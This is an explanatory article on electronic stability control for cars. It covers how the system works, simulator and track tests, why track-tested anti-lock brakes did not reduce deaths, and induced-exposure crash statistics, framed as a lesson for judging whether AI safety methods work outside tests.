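# Electronic stability control: the crash evidence, its adoption, and what it suggests for judging AI safety methods

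## How electronic stability control works and which crashes it can prevent

Electronic stability control (ESC) compares where the driver steers with how the vehicle moves, and brakes individual wheels or cuts engine power to correct a skid. Carmakers sell it under many names, including Electronic Stability Program, Vehicle Stability Control and StabiliTrak. It first appeared in 1995 in a Mercedes-Benz luxury car, with parts from the German supplier Bosch. More than 350 million vehicles have Bosch's version, according to *Electronic stability control builds the foundation for SAFER ROADS* (Nesbitt, 2025).

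ESC is a useful case because researchers measured its effect on real roads while it was still spreading. For more than a decade, cars with the system and nearly identical cars without it drove on the same roads, and police routinely recorded their crashes. Few safety measures get a test like that. Developers of AI safety methods (training techniques, filters and monitors meant to reduce harmful or unintended behaviour by an AI system) face much the same question as the car industry did, which is whether something that works in tests also works outside them.

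### How a driver loses control

When a driver steers, the front tyres push the nose of the car round and the rear tyres keep the tail in line behind it. Each tyre can supply only so much sideways force before it slides. If the front tyres reach that limit first, the car turns less than the driver steers and runs wide of the bend, which engineers call understeer. If the rear tyres reach it first, the tail swings out and the car turns more than the driver steers. This is called oversteer, and the car spins unless the driver corrects it quickly. A car can both understeer and oversteer during one violent lane change.

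Most drivers have almost no practice at either. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems*, the 2006 proposal by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to make ESC compulsory, puts the limit of familiar handling at a sideways acceleration of about half of gravity on dry pavement. Below that limit, the car's heading changes in proportion to the movement of the steering wheel. Above it, the response changes and can lag, so the driver's usual habits are wrong. A skilled driver can often correct a spin by countersteering (briefly turning the wheel away from the intended direction), but an average driver in a panic probably won't.

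Even a skilled driver cannot always steer out of a skid. *Safety and Performance Enhancement*, a 2005 Bosch paper by Liebemann, Meder and colleagues, explains that steering does less to rotate a car as its sideslip grows. Sideslip is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels. Steering loses its effect by about 12 degrees of sideslip on dry asphalt and by about 2 degrees on polished ice. Two degrees is roughly the most that a driver meets in everyday traffic. ESC relies on braking individual wheels, which still turns the car at those angles.

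### From four sensors to one brake

ESC uses much of the hardware that cars already had for anti-lock brakes and traction control. Anti-lock brakes, which did better on test tracks than in crash records, ease the pressure on a wheel that is about to lock. Traction control holds back a driven wheel that spins under acceleration. Together they supplied a speed sensor at each wheel, valves that control each brake's pressure separately, and a way for a computer to apply a brake or reduce engine power without the driver. *VDC, The Vehicle Dynamics Control System of Bosch*, by van Zanten, Erhardt and Pfaff, describes a system that regulates engine torque and brake pressure with traction-control components. ESC adds mostly sensing and software, so it costs less than anti-lock brakes. NHTSA estimated that anti-lock brakes cost $368 per vehicle and that adding ESC cost another $111, in 2005 dollars.

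The system measures wheel speed, steering wheel angle, sideways acceleration and yaw rate, which is how fast the car turns about its vertical axis. NHTSA illustrates yaw rate with a car following a large circle painted on a parking lot. If the car takes 10 seconds to get halfway round, it has turned 180 degrees, so its yaw rate is 18 degrees per second.

From speed and steering angle the computer then calculates the intended yaw rate: how fast the car would be turning if its tyres were gripping normally. The standard formula simplifies the car to one front wheel and one rear wheel in a steady turn:

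r = v·δ / (L + K·v²/g)

Here r is the yaw rate in radians per second, v the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels, L the distance between the axles and g the acceleration due to gravity. K is the understeer gradient, which measures how much extra steering the car needs as it corners harder. A car understeers if K is positive and oversteers if K is negative (*Traction and Stability Control using Fuzzy-based Controller Integration for Electric Vehicles*, 2023). *Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing* (Pitschi, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) reports that designers still typically derive the target from this kind of model.

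The target yaw rate must also stay within what tyre grip allows. In a steady turn, sideways acceleration equals speed times yaw rate (v·r), and the tyres cannot supply more than μ·g, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is gravitational acceleration. *Extended Pacejka Tire Model for Enhanced Vehicle Stability Control* (2023) therefore caps the target yaw rate at μ·g/v.

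For example, suppose a driver travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) turns the front wheels by 2 degrees, or 0.035 radians. If the car has a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and an understeer gradient of 0.03 radians, the denominator is 2.7 + 1.9 = 4.6 metres, and the yaw rate r is 0.19 radians per second, or about 10.8 degrees per second. The driver is steering for a bend with a radius of roughly 130 metres, which the car can follow on dry pavement at a sideways acceleration just under half of gravity.

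Now put the same car on ice with μ = 0.2. The ceiling is 0.2 × 9.81 / 25 = 0.078 radians per second, or about 4.5 degrees per second, less than half of what the driver wants. At that speed the tightest curve the car can follow has a radius of nearly 320 metres. If it keeps its speed, then two seconds later it is some five and a half metres wide of the driver's line, which is more than the width of a lane. No choice of wheel to brake will prevent this, because every force the system can use has to pass through the same four patches of rubber. To hold the 130-metre bend on that ice, the car would have to be doing about 58 km/h. ESC cannot create grip, hence the qualifier "within physical limits" in the European Commission's *What is Electronic Stability Control (ESC)?*

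On ice, ESC can keep the car pointing along the path it is able to follow. According to NHTSA, a car going much too fast will still drift off the road, but it will not spin. Preventing a spin helps because a skidding car often hits things with its side, where, as Liebemann and colleagues point out, the occupants have less protection than in front.

The computer then compares the car's actual rotation, measured by the yaw-rate sensor, with the target. In a version NHTSA describes, it also divides the car's sideways acceleration by its speed to get the yaw rate that matches the path the car is actually taking. (On the ice above, this is about the ceiling of 4.5 degrees per second, so the accelerometer in effect measures the available grip.) Because a car can slide sideways without rotating any faster, the computer also estimates sideslip.

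Stability control does not respond to small differences between the car's intended and actual motion. In the design by Pitschi and colleagues for a driverless race car, the system applies the brakes only when the errors in yaw rate and sideslip pass a threshold and the car is moving fast enough and sliding far enough for them to matter. The team tuned the thresholds by hand to balance stability against needless interventions.

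The system then selects a wheel to brake. In a left-hand bend, if the tail is sliding out, the system briefly brakes the right front wheel, and the drag on that side twists the nose back to the right. If the car is running wide, the system brakes the left rear wheel instead, which twists the nose into the bend. Braking also reduces a tyre's sideways grip somewhat, and at these two wheels that loss helps turn the car in the same direction as the drag. Most systems also cut engine power to slow the car. The US legal definition of ESC, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), requires a means of cutting engine power.

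Tyres are a weak point in this system. K depends on how stiffly they resist sliding sideways, which changes with wear and temperature. In the tests behind *Extended Pacejka Tire Model for Enhanced Vehicle Stability Control*, the stiffness of a high-performance summer tyre rose by 30 percent when the tread wore down by 60 percent, and dropped by 20 to 25 percent between cold and hot. A controller with fixed settings may then brake too early, or aim for the wrong yaw rate in a dangerous bend and make matters worse. Because a sound design does not guarantee a given benefit across millions of cars with worn, cold or mismatched tyres, the benefit has to be checked by counting crashes.

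### Which crashes should change

This mechanism suggests, even before any crash data are examined, that ESC should matter most in single-vehicle crashes, those that involve only one moving vehicle, and especially when a car skids off the road into a tree or a ditch. It should do nothing for a driver who falls asleep and drifts off the road with all four tyres gripping. Page and Cuny, in *Is ESP Effective on French Roads?*, call this a guidance problem. They could not separate it from loss of control in the French police records, and they assumed that it was rare. If it isn't, it limits the benefit that any study of run-off-road crashes can find. For example, if a quarter of those crashes were guidance problems, a perfect ESC would still prevent only 75 percent.

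Page and Cuny also sorted crashes by each driver's situation, so a collision between two cars counts as two situations. ESC could help in only five of their 40 situations, all involving a loss of control or a guidance problem. According to earlier estimates they collected for Germany and France, loss of control caused 20 to 25 percent of injury crashes and around 40 percent of fatal ones.

Before most of the field studies were done, Sferco, Page and colleagues (2001) examined 1,674 accidents from five European countries in *POTENTIAL EFFECTIVENESS OF ELECTRONIC STABILITY PROGRAMS (ESP)*. They judged that ESC would have had some influence in about 18 percent of the injury accidents and 34 percent of the fatal ones. "Some influence" includes making the accident less likely, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of crashes avoided. Among accidents that investigators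 had attributed to loss of control, the team expected a benefit in only 42 percent of the injury cases and 67 percent of the fatal ones.

Electronic stability control should also sharply reduce rollovers, because it helps keep cars on the road, and they seldom tip over on flat pavement. An audit that NHTSA cites found that about 95 percent of single-vehicle rollovers began when something tripped the vehicle, such as a kerb, soft soil or a guard rail. In another set of NHTSA data, 88 percent happened after the vehicle had left the roadway. The reduction should be largest in first-event rollovers, where overturning is the first harmful event rather than the result of an earlier collision. A vehicle that trips has usually been sliding sideways, which stability control is designed to prevent. Liebemann and colleagues report that rollovers made up 2 percent of US crashes in 2002 but a third of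 all occupant deaths.

Light trucks and vans (LTVs), the US category that covers SUVs, pickups and vans, ride higher than cars and roll over more easily. A rough measure of a vehicle's resistance to tipping is half the distance between its left and right wheels, divided by the height of its centre of gravity. This gives the sideways acceleration, in multiples of gravity, at which a rigid vehicle would tip. For ordinary cars, it is well above what the tyres can produce, so a car on flat pavement slides before it tips. A tall, loaded van has much less margin. Preventing a skid should therefore save more lives per LTV than per car. It is less obvious that the *percentage* reduction should also be larger, but it should be if skids cause a larger share of crashes in LTVs than in cars. This is plausible because a slide that leaves a car on the verge can put an SUV on its roof. Some SUVs also have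 a function that brakes the outer front wheel when the vehicle is about to tip, even if it is still following the driver's intended path.

Steering loses its effect at a much smaller angle on ice, so drivers need ESC sooner and can do less without it. But slippery roads also give the brakes less grip, and some cars will be going too fast for anything to help. NHTSA expected the greater need to outweigh these limits, making ESC especially valuable on slippery surfaces. That seems right if a driver has slightly misjudged a wet bend, but doubtful if the bend is icy and the driver has badly misjudged it.

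ESC does not help a car that is hit from behind while waiting at a red light. Dang's evaluation for NHTSA, *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems* (2007), lists other crashes that ESC could not have prevented, in which the vehicle was parked, reversing or moving at under 10 miles per hour, or its driver was not at fault in a collision on a dry road. The number of these comparison crashes can stand in for how much the vehicles were driven. The mechanism supports at most a modest effect on collisions in which the driver was at fault, because some of those drivers skidded into the oncoming lane but many others ran a stop sign without losing control. The mechanism gives no clear prediction for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists.

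These predictions assume that people drive the same way with ESC as without it. If they go faster because they feel safer, the gains shrink, and crashes that ESC cannot prevent might increase.

### What a percentage refers to

Effectiveness is the percentage by which a device lowers the risk of a given type of crash. Suppose 10,000 cars without ESC have 50 single-vehicle crashes in a year, and 10,000 otherwise identical cars with ESC, driven just as much by similar people, have 30. The effectiveness of ESC against single-vehicle crashes is (50 − 30) / 50, or 40 percent.

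But those first 10,000 cars also had other crashes, say 250, in car parks, at junctions and in queues. If ESC prevents none of these, the total falls from 300 to 280, a drop of under 7 percent. Both figures describe the same 20 crashes. These proportions are realistic. Dang cites a 2004 study by Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, in which ESC cut single-vehicle crashes by about 41 percent and all crashes by 7 percent. Dang's own figures for cars are 26 percent and 8 percent, and the second partly reflects a fall in at-fault collisions with other vehicles. In Britain, Thomas, in *Comparative Accident Rates of Vehicles Equipped with Stability Control*, found only 3 percent fewer crashes overall, but a much larger effect on slippery roads.

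Preventing single-vehicle crashes reduces serious and fatal injuries by a larger percentage than it reduces crashes overall. By NHTSA's count, only about one in seven vehicles in police-reported crashes hit something other than another vehicle, yet almost half of serious and fatal injuries happen in single-vehicle crashes. Cutting single-vehicle crashes of every severity by 40 percent would therefore prevent about 6 percent of crash involvements and nearly a fifth of serious and fatal injuries.

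The same arithmetic can be used to check published results. Page and Cuny cite a German study by Unselt and colleagues in which ESC cut loss-of-control crashes by 40 percent in DaimlerChrysler cars and lowered the overall risk of an injury accident by 16 percent. For ESC alone to explain the 16 percent drop, loss of control would have to account for 40 percent of those cars' injury accidents. But Unselt and colleagues report that skidding accounts for 21 percent of injury accidents in Germany, which would mean an overall drop of only about 8 percent. Perhaps these cars skidded unusually often, the two figures are based on different definitions of a skid, or something besides ESC was making the newer cars safer.

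## Track tests and simulator trials, and why they were not enough

Crash counts take years to build up and, as the German figures show, can be hard to interpret. Simulators and test tracks produce results much sooner, and they let researchers test drivers with and without ESC in the same emergency. Both kinds of test strongly favoured ESC. But anti-lock brakes had done just as well on the track ten years earlier, and they turned out not to reduce deaths.

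### The Iowa simulator study

In 2004 a University of Iowa team tested 120 ordinary drivers in three simulated emergencies in the National Advanced Driving Simulator, where the driver sits in a real vehicle, sees the road on all sides and feels the simulator move as the car would. According to NHTSA, half the drivers were men and half women, with equal numbers from three age groups between 18 and 65. Half drove a simulated SUV and half a midsize sedan, and half the drivers of each vehicle had ESC switched on. NHTSA does not mention whether drivers were assigned to the ESC groups at random. But with 60 drivers in each group and an effect as large as the one the team found, a chance difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the result.

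In the first emergency, a vehicle suddenly backs out of a driveway into the driver's lane on a road with a 65 mph (105 km/h) limit. There is an oncoming vehicle in the left lane, so the driver has to swerve out and back. In the second, the driver takes an easy bend, then meets one that looks similar but tightens. In the third, a gust of wind pushes the car towards oncoming traffic.

Drivers without ESC lost control in 50 of 179 runs (28 percent), and drivers with it in 6 of 179 (3 percent), a reduction of 88 percent. The benefit was about the same for men and women and for each age group. The later journal article, *An empirical study of the effectiveness of electronic stability control system* (Papelis, Watson and Brown, 2010), gives slightly different rates of 30 and 5 percent.

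These are losses of control, not crashes. Papelis (2006), in *Determining Loss of Control as a Means of Assessing ESC Effectiveness*, presents an algorithm that detects loss of control from the vehicle's slip, yaw and yaw rate. ESC works to keep much the same quantities within bounds. The study therefore shows that the system does its job with ordinary, startled people at the wheel, which is worth knowing. Getting from there to crashes on the road takes two more numbers:

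skidding crashes per km = emergencies per km × share in which the driver loses control × share of those that end in a crash

The Iowa team measured the middle term. The first term depends on how people drive every day, and could rise if ESC makes them bolder. The third depends on what is beside the road.

Papelis and colleagues write that their rates match several studies of real crashes. That seems generous, because their rates imply a reduction of 83 percent, about twice the 41 percent that Farmer found for single-vehicle crashes. The match is better for rollovers, which usually begin with a skid. NHTSA estimated in 2006 that stability control reduced rollovers by 71 percent for cars and 84 percent for SUVs.

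WardsAuto's *New study confirms ESC effectiveness* reports that a coalition formed by Bosch and Continental Teves, the two largest suppliers of ESC, paid for the simulator study. A sponsor can hardly influence whether a particular simulated car spins, but the results depend heavily on which emergencies are chosen. *Design of Simulator Scenarios to Study Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control Systems*, by Watson, Papelis and Ahmad, describes creating events that would bring most drivers close to losing control. This is a sensible way to test whether the system works, but it doesn't show how often drivers meet such events.

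### A robot at the steering wheel

A regulator also needs a repeatable test that any production car can pass or fail, so NHTSA removed the driver from the test. In 2004 its engineers tried twelve manoeuvres on five vehicles and eventually chose one called the sine with dwell. These details come from the 2006 proposal that led to the 2007 rule for cars.

The vehicle coasts at 50 mph (80 km/h) on dry pavement. A machine turns the steering wheel one way and then the other in a smooth wave, holds it for half a second (the "dwell") at its furthest point in the second direction, and then returns it to straight ahead. The wave takes 1.4 seconds, not counting the dwell. Drivers steer in roughly this way when they swerve round an obstacle. The machine repeats the manoeuvre with increasing steering angles until the vehicle spins or the angle reaches a set maximum of at least 270 degrees.

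Once the front wheels are straight, a car under control stops rotating almost at once, while a spinning car keeps rotating. The test therefore measures how much of the peak yaw rate, the speed of that rotation, remains after the steering ends. The limits are 35 percent after one second and 20 percent after 1.75 seconds. NHTSA derived them from tests of 40 vehicles and calculated that a vehicle within either limit has at least a 95 percent chance of finishing less than 90 degrees from its original heading.

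In one of NHTSA's examples, a vehicle with ESC switched off recovered from 80 and 120 degrees of steering but spun at 169. One second after its wheels were straight, it was still rotating at about 35 degrees per second. With ESC switched on, the same vehicle recovered from 279 degrees.

A system could pass this test by making the car hardly turn. If it locked both front wheels, for example, the car would not spin but would go straight into whatever the driver was trying to avoid. NHTSA therefore also required the vehicle to move at least 1.83 metres sideways, half the width of a 12-foot lane, within 1.07 seconds of the first steering movement.

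Of 62 vehicles with ESC that NHTSA and the carmakers tested, only one failed to meet the limits, and only when the steering machine turned right first. A few vehicles without ESC also pass, although NHTSA was sure that they would spin on a slippery road. It had no practical way to test that, because nobody can keep the friction of a wet or icy track constant from one day to the next. It also had no test for understeer. NHTSA's proposal therefore specifies the equipment a car must have as well as the driving test it must pass.

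Passing the sine with dwell test shows very little about ordinary drivers, because a machine steers the car. It steers the same way whatever the car does, while a driver might panic or brake. The test also doesn't show that cars that pass will crash less. For that, NHTSA relied on crash records, and it estimated that over 85 percent of the data in its crash study came from vehicles that would meet the proposed standard. Without the crash study, a pass would show only that a car is hard to spin.

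### Anti-lock brakes on the track and on the road

The track results for anti-lock brakes (ABS) were at least as impressive. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) describes tests that NHTSA ran in Ohio between 1988 and 1991 on 14 vehicles with ABS on all four wheels. In 494 straight-line emergency stops with ABS on, no vehicle swung out of line. With ABS off, vehicles did so in 72 of 88 stops on a wet road sealant, the surface where the difference was greatest. ABS also let the test drivers steer round a bend or change lanes while braking as hard as possible.

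Stopping distances typically fell by 5 percent on dry concrete, 14 percent on wet asphalt or concrete and 43 percent on the wet sealant. They rose by 28 percent on gravel, because a locked wheel pushes up a heap of stones that helps stop the car.

According to *Effectiveness of ABS and Vehicle Stability Control Systems* (Burton, Delaney and colleagues, 2004), results like these, rather than crash data, led people to assume that ABS made cars safer overall. Car buyers in one US poll ranked ABS second only to seat belts. In 1991 Congress told NHTSA to consider new braking standards for light vehicles, including ABS.

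By then researchers in Germany had already run a better test. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, report an experiment in which they randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with and without ABS and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Random assignment, which is rare in road safety research, controls for self-selection, the possibility that people who choose cars with a safety device are already safer drivers.

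The experiment tested a prediction of psychologist Gerald Wilde's risk homeostasis theory. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) explains that, under this theory, drivers compare the risk they feel with the risk they are willing to accept, and change how they drive until the two are equal. If the theory is right, better brakes cannot make roads safer for long, because drivers will cancel out the whole gain by taking more risks.

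Evans's *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* found no overall difference in how often the two groups of taxi drivers crashed, but they had different types of crashes. The crashes that ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it seemed to prevent, so it probably still reduced the total harm. This doesn't fit well with the strict version of Wilde's theory, in which changes in driver behavior cancel the whole safety benefit. Taxi drivers may also respond to ABS differently from other people because they spend all day in city traffic.

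American crash records then showed much the same mixture of results. In *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars*, Kahane (1994) compared cars that had ABS with counterparts that did not. The last models without ABS had 431 fatal run-off-road crashes and 1,021 fatal collisions with other vehicles on dry roads, a type of crash on which ABS seemed to have little effect. The first models with ABS had 463 and 858. The ratio of run-off-road crashes to these collisions therefore rose from 0.42 to 0.54, an increase of 28 percent.

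Fatal collisions between vehicles on wet roads fell by 24 percent, and fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, trains and animals fell by 27 percent. The extra run-off-road deaths nearly cancelled out these gains. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a 28 percent increase in run-off-road crashes. In July 1996 NHTSA indefinitely postponed any ABS requirement for light vehicles.

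Evans, who worked for General Motors, studied seven of its models that had no ABS in 1991 and had it as standard in 1992. On wet roads, cars with ABS were 32 percent less likely to run into the vehicle in front and 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less room, so part of this trade-off may have arisen without any change in how people drove. The risk of a rollover, relative to other crashes, was 39 percent higher with ABS, though the standard error was 16 percentage points.

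Three studies published between 2000 and 2002 suggested that the harm was fading. The increase in run-off-road crashes was smaller and no longer statistically significant, and many people concluded that drivers had learned to use the brakes. But these studies covered only two or three years of crashes. They also did not account for the frontal air bags that many models gained at about the same time as ABS, so ABS looked better than it was.

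Kahane and Dang corrected for air bags in the fatal crashes and used data from 1995 to 2007. The table gives their estimates for cars. A minus sign means fewer crashes with ABS.

| Type of crash | Fatal, all roads | Fatal, wet, snowy or icy roads | All severities, all roads | All severities, wet, snowy or icy roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | −1% | +1% | −6% | −16% |
| Running off the road | +9% | +34% | +1% | +13% |
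| Of these, side impacts with fixed objects | +30% | +85% | +20% | +43% |
| Of these, first-event rollovers | +11% | +52% | −3% | +12% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | 0% | +8% | +8% |
| At-fault collisions with other vehicles | −4% | −12% | −17% | −37% |

The estimate for all fatal crashes has 90 percent confidence bounds running from a 4 percent reduction to a 2 percent increase, so a large effect on deaths in either direction is unlikely. The 9 percent rise in fatal run-off-road crashes has bounds of 3 and 15 percent. LTVs show a similar pattern, with 8 percent fewer crashes overall and no clear change in fatal ones. ABS prevents many crashes, but mostly not fatal ones. On slippery roads, where ABS had done so well in track tests, cars with it had a third more fatal run-off-road crashes.

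### Why cars with ABS ran off the road

Researchers still disagree about the cause. The simplest suggestion is that drivers did not know how to use ABS. It makes the brake pedal shudder, and a driver who takes this for a fault may let go, or may pump the pedal as people used to do with ordinary brakes. NHTSA's research in the 1990s, including interviews, crash investigations and a simulator study, found no other significant problem. From 1995 the government and the industry ran a campaign to teach drivers to press the pedal hard and keep pressing.

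Drivers' ignorance about ABS probably explains part of the early increase, which was much larger than the later one, but it doesn't easily explain why there was still an increase in data running to 2007. A British survey by the transport research organisation TRL also suggests that ignorance is only part of the explanation. Drivers who knew more about ABS reported fewer accidents, but among women, even the best-informed drivers of ABS cars tended to report as many accidents as drivers of cars without it.

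Perhaps drivers took more risks because they trusted the brakes. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which the taxi drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. Burton and colleagues cite an American study that unexpectedly found that cars with ABS were 23 percent more likely to run into the vehicle ahead on dry roads. The margin of error was 15 points, so this is weak evidence. When NHTSA measured speeds at the roadside, drivers with ABS were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

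A third explanation is that ABS lets drivers steer off the road. A frightened driver may brake hard and turn the wheel sharply at the same time. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight on despite the steering, perhaps into the car in front. With ABS, the car turns and may leave the road sideways. This would account for fewer collisions with other vehicles and more side impacts with trees, without assuming that ABS makes people drive more boldly. The track tests would not have revealed the problem, because the professional drivers knew how gently to steer. This explanation fits the crash types better than the others do, but NHTSA's research did not confirm it.

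Two economists, Harless and Hoffer, found that the early increase was almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. Between 1993 and 1995, drinking drivers of cars with ABS had 64 percent more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers had 11 percent fewer. This does not explain why the drinking drivers crashed more, and Kahane and Dang write that after fifteen years of research by NHTSA and others, they still have no convincing explanation.

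ESC had a clear advantage over ABS because it needs no particular action from the driver. ABS does nothing until the driver brakes, and a driver who brakes wrongly can defeat it. This was a good reason to expect better results from ESC, but engineers had also had good reasons to expect ABS to save lives. By 2006 NHTSA was basing its estimates of lives saved by ESC on crash records. The agency declined to require the extra function that stops tall vehicles from tipping, because there were no crash data on it yet.

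The ABS results also affect how to read later figures for ESC. Every car with ESC also has ABS, and NHTSA compared these cars with cars that had only ABS. It found that ESC cut fatal run-off-road crashes of cars by 36 percent. If ABS had first raised these crashes by 9 percent, cars with both systems would have 1.09 × 0.64 = 0.70 times as many as cars with neither, a reduction of about 30 percent.

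### Heavy trucks

Researchers had to estimate the benefit of stability control for heavy trucks before there was enough crash data to measure it. Woodrooffe, Blower and Green explain in *Analysis of Stability Control Systems for Tractor-Semitrailers* that too few trucks had the system and that the national crash files contained too little data linking crashes to it. They instead combined several substitutes, including the crash records of trucking fleets.

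One substitute was hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which connects real components to a computer model of the rest of the vehicle. The team simulated a fully loaded 36.4-tonne truck entering a bend with a 68-metre radius, like a motorway exit, at increasing speeds until it rolled over. With only anti-lock brakes, the truck could enter at up to 63 km/h. A simpler system that only guards against rollover raised the limit to 71 km/h, and full ESC raised it to 80 km/h. ESC did better because it detected the danger earlier and also braked the front axle. Holding 80 km/h throughout the bend would take a sideways acceleration of about 0.74 g, against 0.46 g at 63 km/h, so the gain depends on slowing the truck in time.

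The simulator could not reproduce every kind of crash, and it was weakest on loss of control, where ESC should differ most from the simpler system. For those cases, a panel of scientists read detailed reports of real crashes and judged how likely each system was to have prevented them. They found that of 83 crashes the selection rules had classed as loss of control, 37 showed no identifiable sign that the truck had begun to spin, and most of those were plain rollovers. The team adjusted its national totals to account for this before scaling its estimates up to the whole country.

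Woodrooffe and colleagues designed the parts of the study to overlap, so that agreement between them would make the result more credible. This helps guard against a fault in one method, but less well against a fault the methods share, and both the simulation and the panel had to assume how a driver would act. Researchers who had used only these methods on ABS would not have predicted that more cars would run off the road.

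In 2015 NHTSA nevertheless made ESC compulsory on new truck tractors and large buses, relying on estimates of this kind. Because the estimates are forecasts, they are not evidence that truck crashes fell after the rule. Showing that would require comparing crash records for tractors with and without ESC, using data that reliably identify which tractors have it.

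## Comparing crash types in the same car models with and without the system

By about 2003, enough cars had ESC for researchers to look for its effect in crash records. Police record which vehicles crashed and how, but nobody records how far the other vehicles travelled without crashing. If a model has fewer crashes after it gains ESC, the system may be working, or fewer of the new cars may be on the road, or their owners may drive less. Researchers in Sweden, the United States and Britain dealt with this problem by comparing one type of crash with another.

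### Replacing mileage with other crashes

Crashes that ESC could not have prevented, such as being hit from behind at a red light, can stand in for distance, because how often they happen to a particular model depends mainly on how many of those cars are on the road and how much people drive them. Researchers call this method induced exposure, and it needs only four counts:

| | Cars without ESC | Cars with ESC |
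|---|---|---|
| Comparison crashes, which ESC could not have prevented | a | b |
| Relevant crashes, such as running off the road | c | d |

If ESC does nothing, the two kinds of crash should rise or fall together, so d/c should equal b/a. If it works, d/c should be smaller:

effectiveness = 1 − (d/c) / (b/a)

This calculation needs no mileage data because the distances travelled cancel out. If the cars without ESC travel M₀ kilometres in total, the cars with it travel M₁, and every kilometre carries the same risk k of a comparison crash, then a = k·M₀ and b = k·M₁, so b/a = M₁/M₀. The relevant crashes are c = r₀·M₀ and d = r₁·M₁, where r₀ and r₁ are the risks per kilometre without and with ESC. Dividing d/c by b/a therefore leaves r₁/r₀, the ratio of the two risks. Statisticians call (d/c)/(b/a) an odds ratio, and a value of 0.5 means that ESC halved the odds of a relevant crash.

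The weak point is k, which has to be the same for both groups of cars. af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024), in *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*, accept that drivers who did not cause their crashes are a reasonable sample of everyone on the road. They object that the person deciding who caused each crash is usually a police officer, and officers judge differently. Mistakes about who caused a crash generally make an effect look smaller than it is.

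### The cars and crashes in the 2007 US study

The largest of the early studies was Dang's, completed for NHTSA in 2007. It covers models that went from having no ESC to having it as standard equipment. For example, it compares the Acura 3.5RL from 1997 to 1999 with the same car from 2000 to 2004. Chevrolet sold the Corvette with optional ESC from 1998 to 2000, so the study skips those years and compares the 1997 Corvette with those from 2001 to 2004.

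Researchers had to leave out models on which ESC was optional. They identify a crashed car by its vehicle identification number, which gives the make, model and year but not whether the buyer ordered ESC. Leaving these models out also removes the most obvious kind of self-selection, because nobody in the sample chose ESC as an extra.

The fatal crashes come from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), the US government's record of every fatal road crash, for 1997 to 2004. Crashes of all severities come from police reports in seven states (California, Florida, Illinois, Kentucky, Missouri, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin). NHTSA had files from 21 other states but could not use them, in most cases because they lacked vehicle identification numbers or stopped in 2000. California's files also lack these numbers, but Dang included the state because of its size. She used only its Mercedes-Benz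 crashes, since make and model year were enough to tell which of those vehicles had ESC.

In the comparison crashes, the vehicle was parked, reversing or barely moving, was hit from behind, or was in a dry-road collision that was not its driver's fault.

Crashes in which the car was barely moving make the best comparison, because ESC does not act at that speed, but too few people die in them to rely on them alone. The comparison group excludes collisions on wet roads, even when the police found the driver not at fault, because many of them follow a loss of control and the police may have blamed the wrong driver.

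### Working through the fatal crashes

In the fatal data, cars without ESC had 166 comparison crashes and ran off the road 217 times. Cars with ESC had 183 comparison crashes and ran off the road 154 times. The comparison crashes suggest that the cars with ESC did about 10 percent more driving, so without any benefit they should have run off the road about 239 times. The effectiveness is

1 − (154/217) / (183/166) = 1 − 0.710/1.102 = 36 percent.

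With a few hundred crashes, some of this could be luck. The chi-square test measures how far the four counts are from what they would be if ESC made no difference. Cars with ESC account for 337 of the 720 crashes in the table, or 47 percent, so they would then account for 47 percent of the 371 run-off-road crashes, or about 174. The actual count is 154, just under 20 fewer, and the other three counts are off by the same amount. Squaring each gap, dividing it by the expected count and adding up the results gives a chi-square of 8.62. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about once in 300 studies.

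The same counts give a margin of error. The natural logarithm of the odds ratio has a standard error of about √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), or 0.15 here. The 90 percent confidence bounds on the effectiveness are therefore 18 and 50 percent. The smallest count adds the most to the standard error. Only 12 fatal rollovers happened in cars with ESC, so the 70 percent estimate for rollovers has wide bounds of 46 and 83 percent.

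The table gives Dang's results for fatal crashes. A minus sign means fewer crashes with ESC, after allowing for the comparison crashes.

| Type of fatal crash | Cars without / with ESC | Change | LTVs without / with ESC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison crashes | 166 / 183 | | 153 / 95 | |
| Running off the road | 217 / 154 | −36% | 191 / 36 | −70% |
| Of these, rollovers | 36 / 12 | −70% | 106 / 8 | −88% |
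| Of these, side impacts with fixed objects | 41 / 23 | −49% | 15 / 6 | −36% (not significant) |
| Of these, all others | 140 / 119 | −23% (not significant) | 70 / 22 | −49% |
| At-fault collisions with other vehicles | 176 / 157 | −19% (not significant) | 108 / 44 | −34% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 46 / 69 | +36% (not significant) | 56 / 37 | +6% (not significant) |
| All fatal crashes | 676 / 642 | −14% (not significant) | 583 / 261 | −28% |

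NHTSA calls a result "significant" here if chi-square reaches 2.71, rather than the usual 3.84. It uses this one-sided test when it expects a device to help or, at worst, to do nothing. That expectation seems optimistic so soon after anti-lock brakes, which came with more fatal run-off-road crashes. In this table, though, the lower threshold changes the significance of only one result, for at-fault collisions of LTVs, where chi-square is 3.64. The 14 percent drop in all fatal crashes of cars isn't significant even at the lower threshold.

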